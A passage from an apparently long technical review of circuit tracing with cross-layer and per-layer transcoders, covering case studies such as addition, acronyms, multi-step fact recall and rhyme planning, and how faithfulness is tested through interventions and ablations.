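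A feature for one pair of last digits avoids the problem. It could receive an input of 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9, and fire only if the total exceeds 1.5. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then fire for any of the ten pairs that give that last digit, such as 6 and 9 or 0 and 5.

The model's own neurons have the same limitation, so the model also needs an intermediate step, but that step doesn't have to be a lookup table. In the joint review *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task show lookup features and no helix. Transcoder training rewards preserving information but not preserving its geometry, so the dictionary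 may "shatter" a smooth curve into many separate features.

The separate paths have better outside support. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons, also found that models add by combining rules about magnitude with rules about remainders. The lookup table is the finding that could depend most on the CLT.

### Suppressing one path at a time

Ameisen and colleagues reversed each group of features in turn:

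| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | The model answers 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The magnitude path weakens, but the ones-digit path doesn't |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | The likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | The likely answers spread over a wider range |

Reversing either last-digit feature weakened the whole ones-digit path and left the feature for "near 92" mostly intact. This is better evidence than the exact digits of the answers, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into those. The answer 98 has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the circuit had lost the 6 and added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, losing the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

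The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires on text that contains no written sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the 6 and 9 feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The 6 and 9 feature also fires in a table of astronomical observations, where a period starts at minute 6 and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

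### Three letters for one acronym

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" along three paths, one for each letter. Features for "Digital" activate features for D as the first letter, those for "Analytics" activate features for A as the second, and those for "Group" activate features for G as the third. The organisation is fictional, so the model has to build the acronym from the words.

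Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt, where MLP features strengthen it. Some letter features act on "DAG" indirectly, through another group of features that promotes any acronym starting with "DA". Each word also has a weaker, direct route to the output through attention heads alone. Separate features detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already starts with N, and these also promote "DAG".

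When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for one word, the features for that word's letter weakened. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "DA" group, as the graph predicted.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model can work out the letters of an acronym in parallel, but some questions require steps in sequence. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at 98% probability. It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state.

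The graph contains two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features together promote "Austin". The other route is a direct edge from Dallas to the features that promote "Austin". The features in the Texas supernode are narrower than its label. One, for example, responds to law and government in the state.

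Reversing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). For a more specific test, the researchers reversed the Texas features and added features for another place, which they took from a matching prompt. For California, for instance, they used a prompt about the state containing Oakland. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

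| Features added | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain these answers, because Dallas was still in the prompt. The later part of the circuit seems to take a place and find its capital. Swapping in places that aren't US states took four times the strength, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that those places' features fit less naturally into this circuit. Birardi and Paulo's swaps in Gemma 2 2B, described in the previous section, also worked for most states.

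Other factual answers come from paths that run in parallel. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" 65% of the time. One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from features for Michael Jordan, promotes basketball and suppresses football. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either group of features, "basketball" became much less likely, but the other group changed comparatively little. The labels are approximate here too, since one feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

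### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

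The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "it" were active there and activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line, several words later.

With the rest of the line already written, "rabbit" had a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break raised "habit" to 95%. The researchers also tried adding a feature for "green" at different positions while suppressing the two planned words. The "green" feature affected the last word only when they added it at the line break.

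The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, and suppressing them changed the end of the line from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". In another test, the researchers let the model write the whole second line again, 500 times for each intervention:

| Intervention at the line break | Most common last words |
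|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30% |
| Suppress both and add "green" | green 73% |

They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70% of the new lines ended in the added word, though one of the lines they print as a success ends in "hare". This shows that features at the line break can steer a whole line, but it is weaker evidence about how often the model plans without intervention. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the CLT had missed the features.

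### Familiar names

Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it has no record of him. The difference comes from features that suppress other features, and this suppression is easy to miss in a single graph.

Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that promote an apology. Their input comes partly from features that fire on any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on whenever a name appears, strengthen them. Features for Michael Jordan activate a third group, for known people and known answers, which suppresses both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features.

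When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced uncertain replies, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features alone on the Jordan question did not make the model refuse. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

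The circuit may explain some of the model's mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them heavily made the model refuse to answer. When asked about the less famous Josh Batson, the model declined to answer, and those features were inactive. The circuit apparently responds to how familiar a name is, which is an imperfect guide to whether the model has the answer.

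### About one prompt in four

These are the cases that worked. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, rather than as evidence of how common those mechanisms are. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does on a prompt.

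The work is also slow. A trained analyst can see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, but interventions take more time. Anthropic estimates a few hours per circuit, for prompts of only tens of words.

It helps to study a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means, because a selection of successes can't show how often a convincing graph is wrong.

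### A test against a known circuit

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* provides such a comparison. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to a set of MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of years after it.

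Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and built the attribution graph for this one prompt. For each of the ten likeliest outputs, they took the 16 features with the strongest edges to it. They then ran the prompt with about 100 different starting years. For each one, they calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of every possible answer. Some of the features they found were:

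| Starting years for which it acts | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Promotes years above 12 slightly and years above 60 strongly |
| 06 to 14 | Promotes roughly 10 to 30, suppresses later years |
| 11 only | Promotes years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Promotes early years, suppresses later ones |
| Odd years | Promotes even years, suppresses odd ones |

Like the known neurons, the most influential CLT features promote later years. But a feature like the one in the first row hardly depends on the starting year. It promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790, whereas the known neurons shift with the starting year. Other features depend too narrowly on the starting year and look more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison. The feature in the fourth row pushes in the wrong direction, yet it ranked 14th of 137 in influence on one of the outputs.

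The feature for odd and even years was a surprise. It has no clear counterpart in the earlier study and no obvious use in choosing a later year. In ordinary text, it fires just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons", and Goodfire's researchers interpret it as a general feature for opposites.

One explanation for the differences is that the features came from a single prompt. Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts, which would have filtered out features that matter only for 1711. Another is that Goodfire measured each feature's direct effect in isolation, and many narrow features could together produce a smooth comparison that none performs alone. That would fit the addition circuit, where the CLT also gives separate cases and other methods find something more continuous. In either case, an analyst with only this graph would not easily have arrived at the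 simpler 2023 account.

### Shared features for several languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, while separate features track the language. The groups shared by all three languages contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. Replacing the early features for one language with those for another changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

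The features for opposites appear to act by changing where the model attends. The method can't show this, so the graphs were missing an important step.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, asked whether such shared features exist only because English dominates the training data. They trained 12-layer models on text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90%. They then trained a CLT for each model and scored every feature by how evenly it fires across the languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active text sequences that are in language $l$, the score is

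$$-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l.$$

A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in two scores 0.43, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1.

Scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. A model trained on only the other four languages showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so shared features can form without English. Harrasse and colleagues call these features a property of the architecture, which seems too strong, because their 4-layer models showed no such rise and fall.

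They also found a few late-layer features that are active on more than half of all tokens in one language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made the right word in the new language rank much higher, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes. In Haiku, the researchers could switch languages with features in the first few layers, but Harrasse and colleagues did not find such features consistently. The models differ greatly in size, so this may be a real difference between them.

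In their graphs, the late language features get much of their input directly from the first layers and the tokens. CLTs shorten paths, so per-layer dictionaries might show several steps in between.

The study also suggests why the models do worse in Arabic. The tokenizer splits many Arabic words into small fragments, and features up to layer 3 are used to put them back together. Training a model further on one language mainly changed features in the last layers, which suggests that the problem is weak output features rather than missing shared ones.

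### What other groups reproduced

In the replication section of *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Neuronpedia, August 2025), Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups had reproduced many of the original findings. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on the Neuronpedia website. The graphs generally made sense and showed expected mechanisms, unexpected ones, and parts that nobody could interpret. Most came from small models, whose behaviour was often less interesting than Haiku's.

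Ameisen was also lead author of the paper that introduced the method, so this isn't a fully independent assessment. It does report failures openly, though. In many graphs, there were so many error nodes that the researchers couldn't trace the important circuit.

The review also explains that even a perfect attribution graph describes a model's computation on only one prompt. It can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Finding a general rule requires comparing many prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their 10,000 sums.

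### Similar findings without shared features

Since circuit-tracer at first supported only PLTs, some of the early replications used them. Much of the later work has done the same:

- *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (October 2025) found that the structure of a graph helps to predict whether a reasoning step is correct, although the signs of an error differ between kinds of task.
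- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) found circuits in which features for images and features for concepts combine, including some that take part in arithmetic.
- *DifFRACT* (June 2026) extended the approach from language models to image generators.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is the closest parallel to the Haiku cases. It used PLTs to look for planning in the Qwen3 models and found features for words that the model had not yet written. For example, features for "accountant" made the model write "an" rather than "a" before it. PLTs don't share features across layers, so researchers can evidently find planned words without such sharing. Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

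It is harder to say what CLTs added to the original cases, because Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used only a CLT on Haiku, and there are no PLT graphs of the rabbit or Dallas prompts in that model to compare. They report broad steps, such as a city leading to its state, and a PLT graph could contain the same steps with more nodes for each. With PLTs, an analyst would probably have needed longer to find the steps and might have lost some paths to error nodes. But PLTs would show more of what happens between the steps, which matters for counting the steps the model takes.

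## Testing circuits by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model on a given prompt only because the researcher adds the errors back. Even models that always produce the same outputs may compute them differently. Suppose an MLP's output is the first coordinate of its input, $x_1$, and a second coordinate, $x_2$, equals $x_1$ throughout the training text. A transcoder that outputs $x_2$ then has no reconstruction error. A graph built from it would trace the output back to the features that wrote $x_2$, which the MLP does not use. Researchers can detect this mistake only by changing one coordinate without the other.

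Ameisen and colleagues call how well a replacement model's steps match those of the original "mechanistic faithfulness". They hope to reduce the risk of wrong mechanisms by training on varied text and making the CLT reconstruct every MLP output, not just the model's final answer. This doesn't guarantee the right mechanisms, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength and also require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour for the strongest.

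### Counting a shared feature twice

A PLT feature is easy to change because it writes to only one MLP output. The researcher alters that output and lets the rest of the model run. A CLT feature writes to many MLP outputs, and altering each of them as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a feature reads at layer 1 and writes to the outputs of MLPs 2 and 3, all along a single direction. When the feature is on, MLP 2 writes 1, and MLP 3 reads that and writes half as much, 0.5. The CLT has learned both amounts from their correlation with the feature, so it contributes 1 at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3. In the original model, however, MLP 2's output causes MLP 3's. Switching the feature off should reduce the total from 1.5 to 0.

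| Intervention | MLP 2 output | MLP 3 output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Subtract the feature at both layers during the run | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Set both outputs in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set only MLP 2's output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, MLP 3 has nothing to read after the change at layer 2, so it already writes 0 when the researcher subtracts another 0.5. The excess can become large when a feature writes to a dozen layers, each of which also reacts to the changes at earlier layers.

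### Constrained and iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with constrained patching. They run the model once without any change and record each MLP output $y^{\ell}$. For every layer in a chosen range, they then replace the output with

$$y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a\, d^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $d^{\ell}$ is its decoder direction for that layer, and $M$ is the factor by which they multiply the activation. Setting $M = 0$ switches the feature off, and $M = -1$ reverses it. MLPs inside the range can't react to the change, while those after it run normally. The attention weights keep their original values, so these experiments don't test effects that work by changing where the model attends.

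The last two rows of the table both use constrained patching, but they test different things. If the range ends at layer 3, the researcher sets MLP 3's output, and the result follows by simple arithmetic. If it ends at layer 2, the model computes MLP 3's output itself. That output could have stayed at 0.5, for example if MLP 3 depended on an earlier layer instead of on MLP 2.

There is no ideal place to end the range. An edge in a CLT graph adds up what a feature writes at several layers, so a short range tests only part of it, while a long range suppresses the later effects the researcher wants to observe. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, for example, a feature at layer 3 may receive a different input, but the outputs of MLPs 4 and 5 stay at their preset values and don't reflect the change. If the range covered the whole model, every MLP output would be fixed, and the experiment couldn't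 test any hypothesis about how the MLPs respond.

The best range depends on the circuit. In the acronym graph, the features for "Analytics" act on "DAG" mostly through other features at layer 13 and beyond. The effect of reversing them should therefore level off before the end of the range reaches layer 13, then shrink as the range covers more of the layers that would pass the effect on.

Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range one layer at a time, so each layer's features reflect the changes in earlier layers. These effects are only the CLT's predictions, and errors from repeated encoding and decoding can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because its changes are more precise.

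### Predictions that can't fail

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes a word. A researcher suppresses A, and B weakens. This does little to confirm the graph, because it was nearly certain to happen. The edge from A to B was calculated from A's decoder directions, the fixed attention weights and B's encoder direction. With attention held constant, suppressing A largely repeats that calculation in the original model. If the intervention's layer range extends to the layer where B reads, the result is guaranteed.

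The effects on C and on the word are the real test, because the model's own MLPs have to pass the change along to them. In the acronym circuit, reversing the "Digital" features was almost certain to weaken the features for D as the first letter. The weakening of the "DA" features was better evidence, to the extent that the effect reached them through the letter features.

CLTs probably give fewer predictions of this informative kind. They shorten the paths in a graph, so more influence runs along direct edges, which can hardly be disproved by an intervention. A PLT graph with a longer chain gives more predictions that could turn out to be false.

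### Strong interventions and the choice of layer

Switching a feature off often changes the model's output very little. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activations, and when they added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often used activations well above its normal level. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, several features may share a role, and constrained patching changes what a feature writes at only some of its layers.

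The strength needed also varies between groups of features. In the acronym circuit, the group for D as the first letter has six features, while the group for A as the second has one. Reversing that feature only slightly affected "DAG", but multiplying its activation by −5 had a visible effect. The default settings in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* are −2 for features to suppress and 20 for features to amplify.

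Features never have negative activations in normal use, so these interventions can put the model in states that it wouldn't otherwise reach. A very strong push may change the answer just by disrupting the computation. *DifFRACT*, which uses per-layer transcoders in an image generator, shows how narrow the useful range can be. The researchers strengthened a feature for "right" and weakened one for "left", on prompts for which the model normally drew a red object on the left. They made 80 images at each strength:

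| Strength | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Layout unchanged in 98.8% of images |
| 10 | Red object in the right half in 85% |
| 30 | 59 of 80 images degraded beyond recognition |
| 100 | 74 of 80 images degraded beyond recognition |

They also made the opposite change, which the graph predicted would have no effect because the object was already on the left. The layout stayed the same in 97.5% of images. If the interventions worked by disrupting the model generally, the layout would have changed here too. The people who labelled the images didn't know which intervention had produced them. Another useful control, from *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, is to change the same number of randomly chosen features at the same layers.

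Ameisen and colleagues also typically try many ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which biases the test toward finding an effect. Suppose an irrelevant group of features has a 10% chance of noticeably lowering the answer's score with any one range. If ten ranges gave independent results, the chance that at least one would do so is 65%. Real ranges overlap, so the bias is probably smaller, but a fair comparison would still have to choose the best range for the control features too.

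### Does influence predict the effect of removing a feature?

Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the results with the graphs' predictions. They did this because interventions on selected circuits can't show how reliable graphs are in general.

The first test measured how much removing each feature changed the probabilities of the possible next tokens. A feature's total influence on the output predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using total influence to prune graphs.

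For each removed feature, they also recorded the relative change in the activation of each downstream feature and compared it with the influence that the graph assigned to that pair. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.72. In the three graphs they show in detail, few pairs had a high influence but little measured effect, or the reverse.

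The result is encouraging, but some of the pairs have direct edges, whose effects are almost guaranteed. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it wouldn't reveal cases where the graph shows one feature suppressing another but the feature excites it. The intervention always covered the removed feature's layer and the next two, a choice that the researchers call arbitrary. They report the correlation only for a CLT, so it is unclear whether PLT graphs predict such effects better or worse.

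### The same change in two models

A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the effects at each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues did this at single token positions, with attention held constant in both models. They tried altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder direction to the residual stream, and adding a random direction. They consider altering an earlier feature the most realistic, because the model may hardly use random directions and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions.

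One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared length of their difference is

$$2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

times the squared length of either one. At this distance, then, the replacement model seems to get the size of the effect about right, and most of the error is in its direction. For the largest CLT, the similarity one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

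The errors grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, but its size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the constant normalisation denominators cause this. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also increases the number that later blocks divide it by, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model keeps the old denominator, so it lacks this dampening.

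Larger CLTs were slightly worse on direction and had larger errors in size. Reconstruction error and graph scores both improved with more features, so those measures alone are not enough to judge a CLT.

Ameisen and colleagues repeated the experiment with PLTs. This is the most direct comparison of how faithful the two methods are. They altered features at layer 5 and scaled each change to have the same relative size at layer 6. PLTs predicted the direction of the effects about as accurately as CLTs, and had lower normalised error one layer after the change. Over several layers, errors grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs, perhaps because paths through a CLT are shorter.

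The CLT had a large lead in replacement score on the telephone prompt, but it has no similar lead in these results. Sharing features made the graphs more complete, but it didn't make the replacement model clearly more faithful.

The measurements also look worse than the results of the case studies, where most interventions worked as expected. But the case studies are a much easier test. They change whole groups of features, usually check only whether later groups become stronger or weaker, and use the range of layers with the largest effect. A fully faithful graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

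### Ablation scores depend on the method

Researchers have usually tested circuits built from layer-local parts differently. Marks and colleagues, for example, replaced everything outside a circuit with average values and measured how much of the behaviour remained. This tests whether a set of nodes is sufficient for a task, but not what each edge does. Ameisen and colleagues studied single prompts rather than whole tasks. They point out that a mechanism can be important without being necessary, because other mechanisms may do the same thing in parallel.

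Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that ablation scores also have problems. Their main example was a circuit of GPT-2 attention heads that Wang and colleagues described in 2023. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its faithfulness score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues reported 87%.

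Miller and colleagues varied the method and found that each of these choices mattered:

| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate nodes | Ablate edges | Higher |
| Insert average values | Insert values from another prompt (resample ablation) | Lower |
| Distinguish between token positions | Treat all positions alike | Lower |
| Average the preferences, then take the percentage | Take each prompt's percentage, then average | Higher |

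Ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, but it gave a median score well above 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the ablated model preferred the wrong name.

Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the conclusion. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Measured scores varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

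Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices have no single correct answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". Its weights come from compiling a short program rather than from training, so researchers know exactly what it does. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another input, which changes nothing, so the edge is not part of the circuit under that definition. Zero ablation destroys the information, so under that definition the edge is part of the circuit. When the researchers used the same definition to find circuits and to judge them, all three automatic methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

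Later studies still use different ablation methods. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) ablates by inserting average values. The paper reports that inserting values from other inputs made it easier to get good scores, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses values from other inputs and compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit beat all of its random sets. This baseline helps because the circuits and the random sets are tested with the same ablation method.

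Another safeguard is to repeat an experiment with a second kind of ablation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does. The kind of ablation sometimes makes no difference to the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples teach a model to add 1 to every sum. Ablating certain attention heads made the model give the ordinary sum every time, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values tailored to each prompt.

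Zero is a more natural value for sparse features than for attention heads, because most features are at zero on most tokens. Reversing a feature does not have this advantage. For CLTs, the range of layers is another choice that could affect the results, beyond those Miller and colleagues examined.

### Features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested faithfulness without removing anything, by checking whether a transcoder's output changes in the same way as the MLP's when the input changes slightly. They compared transcoders with sparsified MLPs, which keep only the most active neurons on each token.

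Their test separates the near-copies of single neurons, described earlier, from all other features. They count a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. Two thirds of the way through each model, they found these shares:

| Model | Type | Copies among all features | Copies among feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
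| Gemma 3 1B | PLT | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | PLT | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | PLT | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | PLT | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | PLT | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Copies also made up about 40% or more of the nodes in the late layers of attribution graphs but were much less common in the early layers.

To measure the local response, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum, over its active features, of the matrix formed from the feature's decoder and encoder directions:

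$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}.$$

In the example at the start of this section, the MLP's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is zero even though the reconstruction is perfect.

A per-layer transcoder on Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. The features that copy neurons accounted for all of this, scoring about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. In late layers, the sparsified MLP scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder with the same number of active units. It also came close to the best possible score for that number of active units.

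This suggests that many edges through the other features don't reflect how the MLP would respond to a small change. But the Jacobian describes the response only to very small changes, and removing or reversing a feature is a large change.

A case study on addition provides a test with larger changes. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream:

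| Removed features | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 closest to the neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 features are artefacts of incomplete training. The last row makes this doubtful, because removing these features along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points. The 24 features may be a backup that matters only when the main features are missing.

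The evidence for CLTs is preliminary. In the two CLTs in the table, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of each feature's decoder writes to later layers. Features that resembled neurons less tended to write more to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. The researchers suggest that cross-layer connections may be unfaithful too, since features unlike neurons had matched the MLP poorly in PLTs. However, a feature that correctly captures cross-layer superposition would also write to several layers without resembling any one neuron. They didn't measure how well the CLTs' Jacobians match the model, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

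## Can shared features hide intermediate steps?

During training, a CLT learns which MLP outputs tend to follow when a feature fires in an early layer. These outputs may follow because several layers produce the same feature together, or because a later layer computes something new from an earlier result. If the CLT treats the second case like the first, its graph leaves out a step in the model's computation.

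Lindsey and colleagues mentioned the risk that shared features could hide intermediate steps when they introduced crosscoders. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a small network in which this happens and argued that the training loss encourages it. Their work began as a one-week research sprint, and in the abstract they call their evidence from real language models preliminary.

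### Joint work or a chain of steps

In cross-layer superposition, the later layer would write nearly the same output if the earlier layer's output were removed from its input, so one CLT feature describes both layers well. But in a multi-step circuit, such as the one that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin, the later layer depends on the earlier layer's result, and a faithful graph has to show that dependence.

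Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions that the two layers write. If they are nearly at right angles, the first layer is probably producing an intermediate result rather than an early part of the final feature. They call this unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. That seems too strong, because Lindsey and colleagues found that a single crosscoder feature's direction can change a lot between layers, so a new direction doesn't always mean a new concept.

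Amplification, as in the chain of Copenhagen features, lies between the two cases. The later layer reads what the earlier one wrote and writes the same concept again. Merging the two layers' features into one hides this causal step, but the step doesn't change the concept.

### A network with two known steps

Lange and colleagues set the weights of their network by hand, so they knew exactly how it works. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and calculates

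$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. There is no attention, only two MLPs and a residual stream. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP has one neuron, which reads these four results:

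$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

| $a$ and $b$ | $c$ and $d$ | $e+f$ | $g+h$ | $i$ | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| differ | equal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| equal | differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

The researchers trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 inputs. Both reproduced the two MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second MLP learned the real step. Its features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fire only when the whole expression is true. In the CLT, which had 32 features per layer, no second-layer feature fired once the sparsity penalty was strong enough, and the first-layer features wrote both MLPs' outputs.

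A simplified feature shows how this is possible. Suppose its encoder calculates $a - b + c - d$. The result is 4 when the inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and at most 2 for the other 15 combinations. With a threshold of 3.5, the feature fires only on that combination, so it can write the correct values of $e$, $g$ and $i$ all at once. Three more features of this kind cover the other true cases.

The trained CLT was roughly this sort of lookup table. Only eight of its first-layer features ever fired. Four handled the four true combinations. The other four each detected that one of the pairs was equal, and they cancelled the contributions that would otherwise have made the answer wrong.

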